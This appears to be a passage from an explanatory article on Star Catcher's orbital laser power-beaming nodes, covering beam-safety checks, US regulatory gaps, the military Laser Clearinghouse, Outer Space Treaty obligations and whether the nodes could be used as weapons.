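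Ahmad reports that Star Catcher plans to check that the path between the node and its customer is clear by comparing it with the predicted positions of other satellites. Those predictions can be off by about a kilometer, so the company would have to leave a wide margin. If it paused the beam whenever a satellite was due to pass within 1 kilometer, the pauses would come about every 45 minutes with 11,000 satellites below the node, and every 30 seconds with a million. Each pause would last only about a fifth of a second, so customers would lose less than 1 percent of their power.

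The check protects only satellites whose orbits Star Catcher knows. The US military leaves the orbits of some secret satellites out of its public catalog, so the company has good reason to ask the military for help.

The node also has to switch off when it loses its target. At 1,000 kilometers, a mirror that slips by one milliradian per second moves the spot 10 meters in a hundredth of a second. Some data lasers wait for a signal from the receiver before they fire. A 2017 filing with the FCC, *Exhibit on Satellite Laser Demonstration*, describes a half-watt laser that sends data only after it has locked onto a beacon at the ground station. Star Catcher's customers won't carry beacons, so a node would need another way to confirm its aim, such as a camera image of the customer's satellite.

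AeroVironment (2026) describes automated checks that a laser weapon runs each time an operator presses the fire button. They confirm that the laser is pointing away from protected zones, is working normally, and has locked onto a target. A power node could run similar checks throughout each transmission.

Aetherflux, another startup that wants to beam laser power to Earth, is designing its satellites to lock onto only verified ground stations, according to a company profile from the Space Frontier Foundation. This restriction could also make it harder for a hacker to redirect the beam. Star Catcher doesn't appear to have published how its satellites would detect that they had lost their target or how quickly they would shut off the beam.

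### Who approves the laser?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reentries, the Commerce Department licenses satellites that photograph Earth, and the FCC licenses radio. None of these licenses covers a power laser as such.

The closest precedent is Reflect Orbital's test satellite, Eärendil-1, which will unfold a mirror 18 meters on a side. The FCC received nearly 1,900 comments, most of them opposing the mission, according to The Space Review's *Getting to yes—or no*. The FCC approved it in July 2026. In the *Order and Authorization* (2026), the FCC's Space Bureau reviewed the radio frequencies, the collision risk and the plan for bringing the satellite down. It found that it had no authority over the mirror's other effects, and added that the harms people feared were unlikely.

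A power laser would probably get the same treatment. The FCC kept its authority over interference and debris, so it might still ask some questions about a laser, since a satellite disabled by a beam can't steer away from a collision. But the ruling concerned one demonstration satellite, and it doesn't stop other agencies from regulating such missions, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026).

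Unlike a laser beam, a microwave power beam would need a US license, because the law requires one for sending energy by radio as well as for sending messages. International rules define radio waves as those with frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz. Laser light at 850 nanometers has a frequency of about 353,000 gigahertz, so Star Catcher also doesn't have to coordinate its beam through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that manages the use of radio frequencies.

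That gap makes some sense, because narrow laser beams rarely interfere with each other. New Space Economy's *FCC Regulation of Satellite Laser Communications* (2026) argues that applying radio rules to laser data links "would add process without solving the main risks", which include poorly aimed beams and exposed sensors. The argument is even stronger for power beams because they carry far more energy.

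Protostar still needs radio to receive commands and send back results. The FCC offers experimental licenses for missions of this kind, and a simpler temporary authorization for experiments of up to six months. Applicants for either must provide an ITU filing for their radio frequencies and a plan for limiting debris.

In March 2026, the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce proposed a way to fill the gap. A company could apply for a voluntary certificate, other agencies would have 30 days to object, and the office would have to decide within 120 days. If it missed that deadline, the application would succeed automatically. According to The Space Review, the proposal was with the White House in July, and the office said it would need a new law to make the certificate compulsory. Unless Congress passes one, a company could build a power laser without applying for the certificate.

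### Does the Laser Clearinghouse bind Star Catcher?

The Laser Clearinghouse, now part of US Space Command, tries to prevent lasers from hitting satellites by accident. An operator submits the laser's location, firing time and beam direction. The clearinghouse calculates when the path will be clear and sends back a list of permitted times, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Laser tagged*.

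NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory receives lists of times when its lasers must stay off, but some of the lasers have waivers that depend on their power, color and beam spread, according to *Safe laser–beam propagation for interplanetary links*. A registration form from the Laser Clearinghouse (2025) also allows Space Command to certify an operator's own method of avoiding satellites. That would suit Star Catcher's planned grid of 200 nodes with up to 40 customers each, because requesting times separately for as many as 8,000 constantly moving beams would be impractical.

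The military's laser screening isn't mandatory for private companies by default. The Department of Defense instruction behind it, *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016), applies to lasers that the department owns or operates. Other owners can request screening, including for lasers in orbit, and the military provides it "as resources allow", giving priority to lasers in the category that needs the most coordination.

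A contract can make the screening compulsory. The National Science Foundation requires US observatories to follow the military's policy when they shine lasers into the sky, according to NOIRLab, which operates several of them. The Air Force and Space Force could put a similar condition in their contracts with Star Catcher. Neither they nor the company appears to have said whether Protostar's laser went through the clearinghouse. Star Catcher would have good reason to use it anyway, since damaging a military satellite would endanger its largest potential source of government money.

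### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes the United States responsible for what its companies do in orbit and requires it to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of their activities. The FCC's review of Eärendil-1 shows that this supervision can be incomplete. At a congressional hearing in July, Representative Zoe Lofgren said, "No federal agency has the statutory authority to oversee novel space missions."

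The treaty also requires governments to consider other countries' interests. If the United States has reason to believe that a company's beam could harmfully interfere with another country's satellites, it is supposed to consult that country first.

If Protostar damaged a foreign satellite, the government of the satellite's owner could seek compensation from the United States under the 1972 Liability Convention. For damage in orbit, that government would have to prove fault, which could be difficult because a camera ruined by a laser might look like one that failed by itself. Detailed records of where and when Star Catcher fired the laser would help settle such a claim.

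### Could a power node be used as a weapon?

Armed forces have reasons to want beamed power other than pointing a laser at an enemy. The Journal of Space Commerce's *AFWERX Selects Star Catcher for Phase II SBIR Award* lists secure communications, computing and more frequent maneuvers among the military uses that need it. It also warns that satellites running on batteries in Earth's shadow may respond late to threats.

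Star Catcher is openly seeking military business. Envirotec reports that the company's board includes General John Raymond, the first head of the Space Force. Eric Felt, a former director of the Air Force's space vehicles laboratory, advises the company on "dual-use applications", according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Colonel Eric J. Felt Joins Star Catcher as Strategic Advisor*. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military purposes but isn't necessarily a weapon. Rush told The Space Show that Star Catcher is subject to US arms export rules, which could complicate sales to foreign customers.

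A laser that destroys satellites has to be much more intense than one that powers them. A weapon that puts 50 kilowatts on a spot 10 centimeters wide is about 4,700 times as intense as sunlight. If a node sent its full 100 kilowatts through a 0.3-meter aperture, its beam would average less than twice the intensity of sunlight after traveling 1,000 kilometers. A weapon also has to find and track a target that may be trying to avoid it, while Star Catcher's customers would share their orbital data.

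But wider optics would narrow the difference. With the 2.1-meter aperture that a node would need to serve small, distant customers efficiently, the same 100 kilowatts would reach about 80 suns at 1,000 kilometers. That could heat a black, insulated surface to nearly 900 °C, well above the melting point of aluminum. This assumes that the node can combine all its beams on one target, which Star Catcher could design it not to do. At 10 kilometers, even a node with the smaller aperture could reach thousands of suns if its optics could focus that close.

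Blinding a camera takes far less power, so a foreign government could reasonably worry about even a small power laser. The US military already plans for this risk to its own satellites. Its 2016 instruction directs satellite programs to protect against damage from lasers of any origin and mentions the spread of commercial ones.

Analysts have paid more attention to much larger lasers. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) describes the researcher Hibberd's calculations of how far laser arrays would have to be from Earth to keep it safe. The designs start at 1 meter wide and grow tenfold at each step, so the larger ones have little in common with a power node. Companies that beam power know people suspect the technology could be used as a weapon, and Overview Energy has said it isn't building one.

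The timing of Protostar's launch may make other countries more suspicious of it. On September 14, 2026, 17 days earlier, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced weapons in orbit for "space control", according to the U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). Star Catcher has no publicly known connection with those weapons, but a foreign military that sees an American satellite track another spacecraft and fire a laser at it can't easily verify the laser's purpose from a distance.

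The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not lasers. Star Catcher could reduce suspicion by publishing its targets and firing times in advance. It could do that easily for Protostar and its own cubesat, but military customers might not want others to know when their satellites are short of power.
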